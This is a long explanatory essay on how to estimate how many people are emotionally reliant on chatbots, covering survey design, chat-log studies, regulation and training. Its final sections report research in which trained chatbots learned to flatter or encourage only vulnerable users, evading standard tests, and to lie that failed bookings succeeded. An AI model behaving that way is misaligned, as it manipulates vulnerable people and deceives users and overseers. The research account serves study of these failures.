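A sample of 23,000 is large but feasible. Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, got answers from 19,714 people for its 2024 survey. Britain has no public list of adults to draw from, so it writes to a random sample of postal addresses and lets people answer online or on paper. The sample would have to be larger than 23,000, because national surveys weight their answers to match the population, which usually makes an estimate less precise.

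Extra people don't correct wrong answers, however. False positives would inflate a rate this low just as much in a survey of a million.

### A short screen, then a long interview

Interviews can correct many of those wrong answers. A trained interviewer could ask the student who missed lectures what she did the last time the app was down, and whether she stopped calling her friends before or after she installed it. But interviewing 10,000 people at that length would be very expensive, and most of them would have no reliance to report.

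A two-phase survey starts with a short questionnaire for everyone. The researchers then interview everyone whose answers suggest a problem, plus a random share of the rest. England's national mental health survey works like this. Ridout, Keyes and colleagues explain in *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey* that interviewers questioned 6,912 people at home in 2023 and 2024. Clinically trained interviewers then assessed 887 of them for autism, psychosis or eating disorders. For autism, the researchers selected everyone who scored 8 or more on a 20-item questionnaire and 16% of those who scored 4 to 7. Brugha describes an earlier round with a third phase, in which researchers interviewed people who knew the participant. Such interviews would be useful for studying reliance on chatbots too, because a sister may notice lost friendships that the user doesn't mention.

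Suppose researchers screen 10,000 randomly chosen adults for reliance on chatbots, and 400 screen positive. The researchers interview all 400, along with one in 20 of the other 9,600.

| Result of the screen | People | Interviewed | Found reliant | People each one stands for | Estimated reliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 400 | 400 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Negative | 9,600 | 480 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
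| Total | 10,000 | 880 | 62 | | 100 |

The estimate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. If the researchers had not interviewed people who screened negative, they would have found only 60 cases and reported 0.6%. If they had counted everyone who screened positive as a case, they would have reported 4%.

The margin of error for this kind of survey is

margin = 1.96 × √([p(1 − p) + sum of w × r × (1 − r) × (k − 1)] / n)

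where n is the number of people screened and p is the estimated prevalence. The sum runs over the groups in the table. For each group, w is its share of the sample, r is the share of its interviewees found reliant, and k is how many people each interviewee stands for. The positive group adds nothing to the sum, because everyone in it had an interview and k is 1. The negative group adds 0.96 × 0.0042 × 0.9958 × 19, or about 0.076, while p(1 − p) is only 0.0099. The margin comes to 0.57 points, so the estimate is 1%, with a range from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

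Almost nine tenths of the variance comes from the people who screened negative, because the researchers found only two cases among them and counted each one as 20. The formula is only approximate with so few cases, and the upper end should probably be higher.

### Interviewing more of the heavy users

The researchers can get a better estimate from the same 880 interviews. Most of the people who screened negative don't use chatbots at all, so the researchers don't need to interview them. Those who use one every day are much more likely to be reliant than those who use one twice a month. Suppose the researchers interview one in four of the daily users who screened negative and one in 12 of the less frequent users.

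| Group | People | Interviewed | Found reliant | People each one stands for | Estimated reliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened positive | 400 | 400 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Negative, daily users | 960 | 240 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Negative, less frequent users | 2,880 | 240 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Negative, non-users | 5,760 | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 880 | 68 | | 100 |

Of the 880 people interviewed, 68 are reliant, or 7.7%. This percentage applies only to the interviewees, whom the researchers chose because they were likely to be reliant. Weighting corrects for that choice. Each daily user who screened negative had a one in four chance of an interview and so counts as four people, and each less frequent user counts as 12. The weighted total is again 100 reliant people, or 1%.

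The margin shrinks from 0.57 to 0.35 percentage points, so the range is about 0.7% to 1.3%. The first plan would have needed almost three times as many people in both phases to get that precision.

The second plan depends on people admitting that they use chatbots. The plan excludes anyone who says they don't from the interviews, so it would be wise to interview a few dozen of these people as a check. Each occasional user interviewed also represents 12 people, so a mistake about one such user would change the estimate by 0.12 points.

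### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error accounts only for chance in who is sampled, not for any difference between people who take part and people who don't. In the English survey, the response rate was 29.4%, down from 57% in 2014. People aged 16 to 24 made up about 13% of the population but only 4.6% of respondents. Weighting can make each young respondent count almost three times, but this works only if the young people who answered resemble those who didn't.

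People can also drop out between the phases. Ridout and colleagues selected 1,742 people for the clinical assessment, and only about half took part. Suppose half of the 400 people who screened positive refuse an interview, including three quarters of those who are reliant. The researchers would then find 15 cases among the 200 people they interviewed and assume another 15 among the 200 who refused. Their final estimate would be 0.7% instead of 1%, and they couldn't detect the error from the formula.

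Interviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly judged 1% of the non-reliant interviewees to be reliant, the weights would multiply those errors and raise the estimate from 1% to about 1.4%. Two interviewers should separately assess some of the same people, and the researchers should publish how often they disagree. The researchers would also have to write and test the interview, because the clinical interviews in the English survey cover other conditions.

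All this is slow and expensive. Ridout and colleagues' interviewers needed 16 months and 25,080 addresses to complete their 6,912 first interviews. A chatbot survey could run its short screen online and use interviewers only for the second phase, but they would still have to hold 880 long conversations about loneliness, sleep and sometimes suicide. They would need training and a plan for anyone in danger.

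Even a careful survey can produce wrong results if the data are processed incorrectly. In May 2026 NHS England withdrew the survey's chapter on autism because of such an error. Outsiders are more likely to find these mistakes if researchers publish their code and anonymised data along with the estimate.

### Going back after six months

Six months later, the researchers screen and interview the same people again. Suppose that of the estimated 100 reliant people, 55 still are, and that 50 others have become reliant. Prevalence has barely changed, from 1% to 1.05%, but almost half of the reliant people are newly reliant. Incidence over the six months is 50 out of 9,900, or about 0.5%.

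Some of these changes will be errors, caused by regression to the mean or a more lenient interviewer. The researchers could find out how common such errors are by interviewing some people twice within a few days. If 10% of the cases disappear over a weekend, very few of those people have really recovered, and some of the 45 apparent recoveries over six months must also be errors.

The second round also misses anyone who became reliant in April and recovered by August. More frequent rounds would catch more of these episodes, but they would cost more, and people tire of answering. Frequent questions about chatbot use might also make people cut down.

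### One questionnaire, two official answers

Surveys with good samples and a standard questionnaire can still produce very different estimates, as British gambling statistics show. Two official surveys use the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3, and counts a total of 8 or more as problem gambling. *Gambling behaviour*, by Bennett, Spencer and colleagues, reports a rate of 0.4% from the English mental health survey, with a range from 0.2% to 0.6%. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* found 2.7% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. The Commission estimates that 2.4% is about 1.3 million adults, so 0.4% would be little more than 200,000. A third official survey, the Health Survey for England, put the rate at about 1% in 2024 (SBC News, 2026).

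For the mental health survey, an interviewer visits people at home, though most people answer the gambling questions themselves on a laptop. For the Gambling Commission's survey, people answer alone, online or on paper, after an invitation that mentions gambling. Sturgis and Kuha (2021), in *How survey mode affects estimates of the prevalence of gambling harm*, compared eight surveys and found higher rates in those completed online. They thought the most likely reason was that online surveys attract people who also gamble online. A survey about chatbots would face the same problem.

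Comparing existing surveys can't separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of who takes part, so Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025) randomised both in *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*. They invited 6,745 members of a probability panel to either a telephone interview or an online questionnaire. They described the survey as being about "Betting, lotteries and games" in half of the invitations and "Health, wellbeing and recreation" in the other half.

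Each invitation had a 41% response rate, but the share of respondents who had gambled in the past year was 4 percentage points higher with the gambling invitation. The questions were identical, so that invitation had probably attracted more gamblers. The share with at least one sign of a gambling problem was 1.8 points higher, which could be due to chance. Answering online instead of by telephone raised that share by 4.4 points. A longer, more modern list of gambling activities made no clear difference.

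Only 21 people in the online group said they would have answered differently on the telephone. People seem to be poor judges of how an interviewer affects their answers, or reluctant to admit it, so measuring the effect requires randomly assigning people to answer with or without an interviewer.

Of the two official surveys, the mental health survey found that 4.4% of people scored 1 or more on the problem gambling measure, and the Gambling Commission's found 14.3%. Sturgis and colleagues estimate that the invitation and the interviewer together account for 5 or 6 points of that gap. They describe the unexplained part as about a third, but their numbers leave 4 to 5 of the 10 points, which is closer to half. Their experiments also had too few problem gamblers to test the sixfold gap at a score of 8 or more. We still don't know which survey is nearer the truth. People seem to hide their gambling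 from interviewers, which favours the higher figure, but a survey that says it is about gambling also recruits too many gamblers, as the Gambling Commission accepts.

A survey of emotional reliance should therefore invite people to answer questions about health and daily life, without mentioning AI relationships. People should answer the screening questions alone. Embarrassment is harder to avoid in the interviews, but participants could type their answers to the most sensitive questions before the conversation starts. The researchers could also randomly assign some people to receive a different invitation or to answer the screening questions by telephone, and publish how much the results differed along with the estimate.

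The British surveys agree much more closely on who is at risk than on how common problem gambling is. Wardle (2026), in *GSGB*, points out that both the Gambling Commission's survey and older health surveys link problem gambling to online casino games, online slots and gambling machines. Surveys of chatbot users might likewise agree on which products and groups have the most reliance long before they agree on how common it is.

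### Matching answers with chat logs

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages.

| What the researchers looked at | Group | Share showing companionship |
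|---|---|---|
| Main reason for using chatbots, chosen from a list | 1,131 users | 12% |
| Description of the relationship, in the user's own words | 1,131 users | 51% |
| At least one companion-like conversation in the donated logs | 237 donors | 93% |

People can have only one main reason, so someone who uses Character.AI mostly for fun but also thinks of a character as a friend would count in the 51% but not the 12%. The wording probably also raised the 51%, because respondents were asked for a few keywords and given "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, two of which suggest companionship.

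The threshold for the 93% was low, since one conversation was enough to count a donor and donors gave about 20 each on average. The paper also reports that 47.8% of donors whose main reason wasn't companionship had such a conversation. If both figures used the same definition and base, at least 86% of donors would have had to name companionship as their main reason, so the 47.8% probably uses a different definition or base.

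Role-play also makes the logs hard to interpret. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, gives three randomly chosen examples of conversations about emotional and social support. In one, the user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on their legacy in an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy story than a real request for support. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like conversations can be part of a story.

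None of the three figures measures reliance. Neither does the survey's question about whether people would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, which got an average answer of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The study's most useful evidence for future surveys is about who agrees to share their chats. Everyone answered the questionnaire, so the researchers could compare the 21% who donated their chats with the rest. Donors had used Character.AI for longer, were more often single, told chatbots more about themselves and had lower wellbeing. They also used the app less intensively. One sentence in the supplement says the opposite, but in the results each extra point on the intensity scale was associated with about 43% lower odds of donating.

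Estimates from donated logs may therefore be too high, because unhappy people who confide in chatbots are overrepresented, or too low, because the heaviest users donate less. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by modelling who donated, using age, gender, relationship status and length of use. They left out intensity, self-disclosure and wellbeing, which were among the strongest predictors. Donors also chose which conversations to share and could delete passages first, and no model can recover what they withheld.

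In the two-phase survey, the researchers could ask everyone they interview for their logs. Suppose 30 of the 68 reliant people agree, and a company's classifier flags 12 of those 30. Its sensitivity would be about 40%, give or take 18 points. This estimate is imprecise, but nobody can get it from logs alone, because it includes people whose reliance never shows in what they write.

Donated chats are cheap to collect. Zhang and colleagues paid $4 for each survey and a $20 bonus for each donation, a little over $9,000 in all. The privacy risks are a bigger concern. Suicidal thoughts came up in 18% of the conversations in which users disclosed a lot about themselves, and many chats must also contain private information about friends and relatives who never agreed to share it. The researchers let donors remove sensitive passages on their own computers, stored the data on secure servers and published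 only paraphrased examples.

### Letting outsiders sample company data

Chatbot companies hold every user's logs, including those of people who would never donate them to researchers. Independent researchers could draw a random sample of accounts and follow each for three months, so that someone who opens a new chat every night counts as one person. They would score each account with the classifier, then read the chats of everyone with a high score and a random share of the rest. The published result should include the classifier's instructions, the number of accounts, the error rates and how often two readers disagreed, so that others can correct the estimate for mistakes.

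The reading would be feasible. At ChatGPT's average of 26 messages a week, an account would have about 340 messages over three months. If those take half an hour to read, having two people read each of 2,000 accounts would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Heavy users' accounts would take much longer.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle. If the researchers ask for permission first, they get the same selective sample as with donations. If they don't, strangers will read the most private things some people have ever written, and removing names doesn't make a detailed account of a divorce anonymous. As a compromise, readers could work inside the company's systems and take away only labels and totals. The company would then control the computers, so the researchers would need a contract that lets them choose the sample and publish whatever they find. A company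 has little reason to sign one without legal or public pressure.

Access would also help researchers interpret changes over time. Zhang and colleagues studied logs from November 2022 to January 2025, but as outsiders they couldn't tell whether Character.AI had changed its moderation or models during that period.

Company data can improve ordinary surveys too. *Analysis document*, a study of non-response in gambling surveys, starts with 4,301 customers whom a gambling venue had invited to a survey and uses the venue's account records, which include people who didn't answer. A chatbot company could similarly supply the hours of use for everyone invited to a survey. If people who ignored the survey used the chatbot twice as much as those who replied, the survey's estimate would probably be too low. Researchers would need only each person's total usage, not their messages.

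### A week without the chatbot

An experiment could test directly whether people find a chatbot hard to do without. Suppose researchers recruit 600 people who talk to one every day and randomly ask half of them to stop for a week. In the group that stops, 20% report serious distress or lost sleep, compared with 10% of the group that carries on. The difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so stopping caused such trouble for between 4% and 16% of people.

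The experiment can't show which individuals were affected. Sixty people in the first group had a bad week, and about 30 of them would have had one anyway.

Abstinence could also provide evidence of harm. If people who stop using a chatbot start sleeping more and seeing their friends more often than those who keep using it, the chatbot was probably displacing sleep and friends. If they just watch more television, it probably wasn't.

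The experiment wouldn't give a prevalence for the whole population, because people who can't bear to stop won't volunteer, so it is likely to miss the most reliant users. Others will cheat or switch to a different chatbot, though the number who drop out early is informative. Participants know which group they are in, and those who expect to feel bad may report that they do. People who use ChatGPT at work can't easily give it up for a week, and a rule banning only personal conversations is hard to enforce.

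Such a trial needn't cost much, but it raises a difficult ethical problem because a few people may talk only to the chatbot when they feel suicidal. The researchers would have to exclude them, offer the others human support and let anyone resume using the chatbot at any time. These precautions would also remove some of the people the study most needs to count. Recruiting from the two-phase survey would help, because the researchers would already know who is reliant and could report how many of those people they left out.

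### The same questions in every survey

The cheapest improvement would be to add the same few questions about chatbots to national surveys. The questions could cover how often people use a chatbot for emotional needs, how hard a week without it would be, and whether they have lost sleep, work or time with other people because of it. Countries could then compare their results and track changes over several years, as long as the questions stay the same.

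Gambling shows how easily this fails. The English mental health survey asked about gambling in 2007, dropped the topic in 2014 and brought it back in 2023 with a different questionnaire, so Bennett and colleagues can't compare the two results. Their answer options also differed slightly from the standard ones, with "always" instead of "almost always", for example. They estimate that the standard options would have raised the measured rate of problem gambling by about 0.06 percentage points, which is about a seventh of the 0.4% they found.

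Identical wording isn't enough either, since much larger gaps remain between surveys that ask almost the same nine questions. The agencies running the surveys would also have to agree on how people submit their answers and what the invitation says. Where they can't agree, each could use the other's method on a random part of its sample to show how much of any gap comes from the method.

Interview time is also limited. In a trial run, the English survey's interview took 99 minutes on average against a target of 90, and the researchers had to cut questions. Five questions would probably fit, but they would only be a screen, and without follow-up interviews their error rates would be unknown, as with any other short questionnaire. Privacy is less of a problem with a survey than with logs.

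National surveys are also poorly suited to measuring reliance on chatbots. The English mental health survey takes place about every seven years, and ChatGPT is only four years old. The survey excludes everyone under 16 and, because it samples private households, students in halls of residence. To cover these groups, researchers would need separate samples from schools and universities, with parents' consent for the younger children. Parents would learn what the survey is about when asked for consent, so some of the children with the most to hide would probably never take part.

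## What does the number change for lawmakers and regulators?

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 American states this year. By the end of July, 16 states had passed one. Most of this legislation aims to prevent emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, although nobody knows how many people in any of those states are emotionally reliant on a chatbot. The number hardly matters for some rules, but others are hard to justify without at least a rough estimate.

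### Which decisions depend on prevalence

A severe harm can justify a rule even if it is very rare. Suppose one user in a million tells a chatbot that he plans to kill himself, and the chatbot helps him write a suicide note. The company can train the chatbot to offer a crisis line instead, and almost none of the other users will notice. Lawmakers need to know that such cases happen and that companies can prevent them, but the decision is the same whether the rate is one in a million or ten in a million.

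The same reasoning supports a duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harms it can foresee. Prevalence matters more when a court decides which steps are reasonable, because it is fair to expect a company to spend more on preventing a common harm than an equally severe but rare one.

A ban for minors affects far more people. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would prohibit anyone under 18 from using AI companions. By Pew's figure of 12%, 120 of every 1,000 teenagers use chatbots for emotional support. If a ban stopped all 120 and two of them were reliant, it would take support away from 118 others to protect those two. If 40 were reliant, it would take support away from 80 to protect 40. Someone could reasonably vote against the ban in the first case and for it in the second.

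The number matters most directly for planning public treatment services. In a country with 50 million chatbot users, a prevalence of 0.15% means 75,000 reliant people, and 3% means 1.5 million. If one in ten sought treatment each year, and a therapist could take on 50 new patients a year, the country would need 150 therapists at the lower prevalence and 3,000 at the higher. Planners would also need to know how long reliance lasts, since many people with brief episodes would recover before their first appointment.

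### A reminder for everyone or only for flagged users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and a regulator wants it to show a daily reminder to take a break. The company could show the reminder to everyone, or only to users a classifier flags as reliant. Assume the classifier flags 80% of reliant users and 1% of others, and the reminder helps one in ten reliant users who see it, a rate that is probably too high.

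| | If 0.15% are reliant | If 3% are reliant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant users | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| **Reminder for everyone** | | |
| Reliant users who see it | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Other users who see it | 998,500 | 970,000 |
| Other users who see it, per person helped | 6,657 | 323 |
| **Reminder for flagged users** | | |
| Reliant users who see it | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| Other users who see it | 9,985 | 9,700 |
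| Other users who see it, per person helped | 83 | 4 |
| Reliant users missed | 300 | 6,000 |

A five-second reminder every day takes up about half an hour a year. If everyone sees it, then for each person it helps, other users spend a total of about 3,400 hours on it at the lower prevalence and 160 at the higher one. Many people would accept this in both cases because each user loses only half an hour. They might not accept closing the chatbot to everyone from midnight to six, which would also shut out people who use it during night shifts. So the more a measure burdens people who don't need it, the more its justification depends on prevalence.

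Targeting only the users a classifier flags spares nearly everyone who isn't reliant, but if 0.15% of users are reliant, about 89% of those flagged are false positives. A company could still show them a gentle reminder, but it would be wrong to lock their accounts or contact their families. If 3% are reliant, only 29% of the flags are wrong, which makes stronger measures easier to defend. But the classifier then misses 6,000 reliant users per million users, four times the total number of reliant users at 0.15%. Targeting also requires the company to scan everyone's private conversations.

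The classifier may do much worse than this, because a lot of reliance never shows in what people type. If it caught only 20% of reliant users, the targeted reminder would reach 300 of the 1,500 or 6,000 of the 30,000.

Regulators can avoid using the classifier by requiring reminders during long sessions. JCOTS recommends one every two hours for all users, which would interrupt only people who chat that long. The rule would miss someone who opens the app for ten minutes at a time all day, and it would interrupt a programmer who is just working.

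### How 0.15% became 490,000 people

A lawmaker looking for the prevalence of reliance will probably find OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users, or a number derived from it. In the same announcement, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, each estimate amounts to 1.2 million people.

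The coincidence makes headlines about a million people ambiguous, such as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental distress* (2025). *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, from the Australian Psychological Society, gives 1.2 million as the number of people whose conversations suggested suicidal planning. Someone who remembers only "0.15%" and "a million people" could easily link those figures to the wrong problem.

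Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* correctly converted each percentage into a number of people. It then added the two groups to the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania, for a total of nearly three million. But some users belong to more than one group, and the total would be only 1.2 million if the groups overlapped as much as possible. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* described "potentially millions" of users whose conversations indicated emotional reliance, more than OpenAI's estimate supports.

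In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report cited the 0.15% as evidence of pathological emotional dependence, a condition OpenAI hadn't measured. In a separate passage about psychosis and mania, the report gave a count of about 490,000 people, which is 0.07% of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in July 2025. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by the time OpenAI published that percentage, so 560,000 would have been a better estimate.

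Later that month, Psychology Today's *The Emotional Implications of the AI Risk Report 2026* (2026) combined the two passages. It reported that about 0.15% of users showed increasing emotional dependency, "roughly 490,000 vulnerable individuals". The 490,000 count belongs to the psychosis figure. If 490,000 people were 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, ChatGPT would have had only about 327 million users. The article also credits the percentage to researchers from OpenAI and MIT, though it comes from OpenAI's later announcement. The percentage covers a single week, so it can't show that dependency is increasing.

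The site Briefly has since repeated the error in a summary of Psychology Today's article, writing that these people develop dependency "through weekly chatbot use". OpenAI hadn't claimed that ChatGPT caused the attachment.

For a lawmaker, the wrong count is probably less harmful than the changes in meaning. Using 490,000 instead of 1.2 million understates OpenAI's estimate by more than half, but the unknown error rate of its classifier could matter much more. Even the correct count covers the whole world, so a state legislature can't use it to work out how many of its residents are affected.

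### What companies have to report

Better figures could come from the companies, but the main rules in force don't require them to publish one for reliance.

| Rule | What companies must measure or report | Would it yield a reliance figure? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals each year, and crisis protocols | No |
| New York's companion law | No count of users | No |
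| US Federal Trade Commission orders, September 2025 | User numbers, session lengths, complaints and internal research | Possibly, if a company has one |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | User numbers, time spent, ages and handling of crises | Not directly, though companies must act on signs of dependence |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessments and serious incidents for the most advanced models | No |

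California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. The report must give the number of times the company referred users to crisis services, according to the text of the law (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). This is a count of notifications, so one person could account for 30 of them in a month. The law also limits the report to the items it lists, so a company couldn't add an estimate of reliance.

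An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to submit to independent audits, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. The final law contains none of these requirements. They would have helped outsiders study suicide risk, but they wouldn't have measured reliance either.

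New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). They must also remind every user, at least every three hours of continued use, that they aren't communicating with a human (Counsel Stack, *Notifications*, 2026). California requires the three-hour reminders only for users the company knows to be minors. Neither of the New York sections cited here requires companies to count anyone.

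In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure and limit the harm their chatbots may do to children and teenagers. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to respond.

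These orders go further than either state law. The companies had to report monthly figures on users, session length and complaints, broken down by age group, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* (2025). They also had to describe internal studies and experiments. If any company had estimated how many teenagers rely on its chatbot, its answers should include that estimate.

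The public may still never see that estimate, because the FTC can publish confidential answers only in aggregated or anonymised form. An aggregate could also combine figures from companies that define reliance differently. The inquiry is separate from the subpoenas that Anthropic and OpenAI received in October 2026 over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

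China's measures on services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, gives the full text. Companies may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

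The measures require companies to remind all users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a company finds that someone shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must also use pop-ups or similar means to remind them that the content comes from an AI. This second duty could discourage companies from looking for dependence, since it applies only when they find it, although the measures also require companies to be able to warn users about excessive dependence.

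A company must file a safety assessment when it launches such a service, and when it has at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service and how the company handles crises. It doesn't have to include how many users showed signs of dependence, but a company that follows the rules would have the data to count them, and regulators can add items to the assessment. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (somewhat under $30,000), which wouldn't worry a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop offering the service.

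The European Union's AI Act sets transparency and safety duties for general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues describe a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply. For the most advanced models, the code covers risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. A suicide might lead to an incident report, but a user who gradually stops seeing friends almost certainly wouldn't. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. That ban could apply to a chatbot designed to make people dependent, but the company wouldn't have to count dependent users to comply.

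Some American proposals come closer to measuring reliance. Virginia's SB 796 would have required large chatbot companies to identify users who were developing emotional dependence and reduce the risks to them, but the legislature sent it to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study instead of passing it. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, but it would not fund a general count of reliant users. It would also block state laws on the matters it covers.

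A company that already flags users could easily comply with a duty to report how many it flags. But if the number attracted bad publicity, the company could lower it by making its classifier less sensitive. Regulators would therefore need an independent check as well as the count.

### Should lawmakers wait for the number?

JCOTS argues that they shouldn't, and bases much of its case on social media. Companies promised safeguards that often didn't work, while outside researchers struggled to get data. Much of what the public eventually learned came from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. JCOTS quotes the researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who argue that companies in several fields have used the difficulty of reaching scientific answers "to delay accountability".

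The lack of data is a strong argument for making companies disclose what they have. Only they hold the logs, so lawmakers who wait for proof that reliance is common before requiring disclosure may wait indefinitely. It is a weaker argument for a ban, because missing data doesn't show that many people are in trouble. A contributor to Just Security (2026) also wants the United States to act early, with more comprehensive federal rules.

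JCOTS acknowledges that the evidence linking social media to poor mental health remains unsettled. Sceptics can argue that if years of research haven't resolved the question, the average effect may be small, and early restrictions might have deprived many people of something they enjoyed for little benefit. They can also point out that adults had similar fears about comic books, television and video games. But a small average effect can hide severe harm to a few people, the kind of harm a duty of care is meant to prevent.

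Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. Break reminders, which many of the new laws include, carry the first risk. If they help one reliant user in a thousand instead of one in ten, every "per person helped" figure in the example above becomes a hundred times larger. JCOTS recommends reviewing the data a year after a law takes effect, but that would help only if companies had to report whether the reminders changed anything.

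Restrictions can also take support away from people who benefit from it. Bengio and colleagues report that specialist mental health chatbots can produce small to moderate improvements in depression, and that one of their advantages is being available at any hour. They describe the evidence on companion chatbots as mixed. A housebound woman with nobody else to talk to could lose a great deal under a rule that protects other people.

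JCOTS proposes a compromise in which chatbots don't simulate empathy or engage in romance by default, and anyone who wants those features needs an account. People who benefit from the features could keep them, but so could people who are already reliant, who would probably be among the first to sign up. The rule might therefore prevent some new cases but do little for existing ones.

Suddenly restricting a chatbot could make things worse for people who are emotionally reliant on it, as the distress on Replika's forums after the 2023 change suggests. If many people are reliant, lawmakers have more reason to introduce restrictions, but also more reason to do so gradually, because an abrupt change could hurt more people. China's measures require companies to tell users before shutting down a service, where possible, but set no minimum notice period.

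## What does the number change in how models are trained?

A law can make a chatbot remind people to take a break, but training shapes how it replies to a man who says every evening that nobody else understands him. It might say that it will always be there for him, or ask when he last saw his brother. Developers can see that the first reply is worse without knowing how many users are like him, but they need a rough figure to decide how readily a model should treat someone as reliant. If it does so too readily, it will push away many people who only wanted to talk.

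### How approval turns into flattery

Once a model can write fluently, developers train it further by scoring its replies and making replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from paid reviewers, another model that applies written rules, or users who click thumbs up or down.

Suppose a woman complains to a chatbot that her friends have been distant lately. One reply agrees that they are treating her badly, and another asks what happened at the party she mentioned. If people in her position tend to prefer the first kind of reply, training on their ratings makes agreement more likely. A company could also reward replies that lead to longer sessions or a visit the next day. That would favour useful answers, but also affection and reluctance to say goodbye, if those bring people back. Either kind of training could make users more reliant, even if nobody at the company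 wants that.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that one of several changes in the update was a new reward based on users' ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. In Anthropic's disempowerment study, users also gave the more worrying conversations a higher share of thumbs up than average.

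### When 2% of users are vulnerable

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. They started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training, and used language models to simulate users' ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by things like drugs, theft or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

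The researchers then made 98% of the users reward sound advice and only 2% reward encouragement. The background descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while still giving everyone else sound advice. It did the same when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in them set the two groups apart.

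In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 20 are vulnerable. Frank replies get a thumbs up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while flattering replies get one from 30% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones.

| What the model does | Thumbs up from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs up from 20 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is frank with everyone | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Flatters everyone | 294 | 18 | 312 |
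| Flatters only the vulnerable users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Flattering only the vulnerable users gets the most approval, and would even if there were two of them instead of 20. Total approval rises by less than 2%, so a developer who watched only the average would see a slight improvement. Low prevalence therefore doesn't make the training problem small. Nor does it make examples scarce in a product as large as ChatGPT, where 0.15% of weekly users is well over a million people. However, a model can single out only users whose vulnerability shows in what they write or in what it remembers about them.

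Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the test scores.

Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in the therapy setting. It partly backfired in the travel-booking setting, where the chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the false claims, but the chatbot started talking users out of booking instead.

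None of these users were real, and the therapy conversations consisted of a single reply. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, not to keep people coming back, so the study doesn't show that today's chatbots make vulnerable people reliant. The researchers tried to train on conversations of up to ten steps, which would be closer to how reliance develops, but the training became unstable.

### Flattery in relationship advice

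Real conversations also show that chatbots flatter some people more than others. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after counting each user only once. A classifier found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

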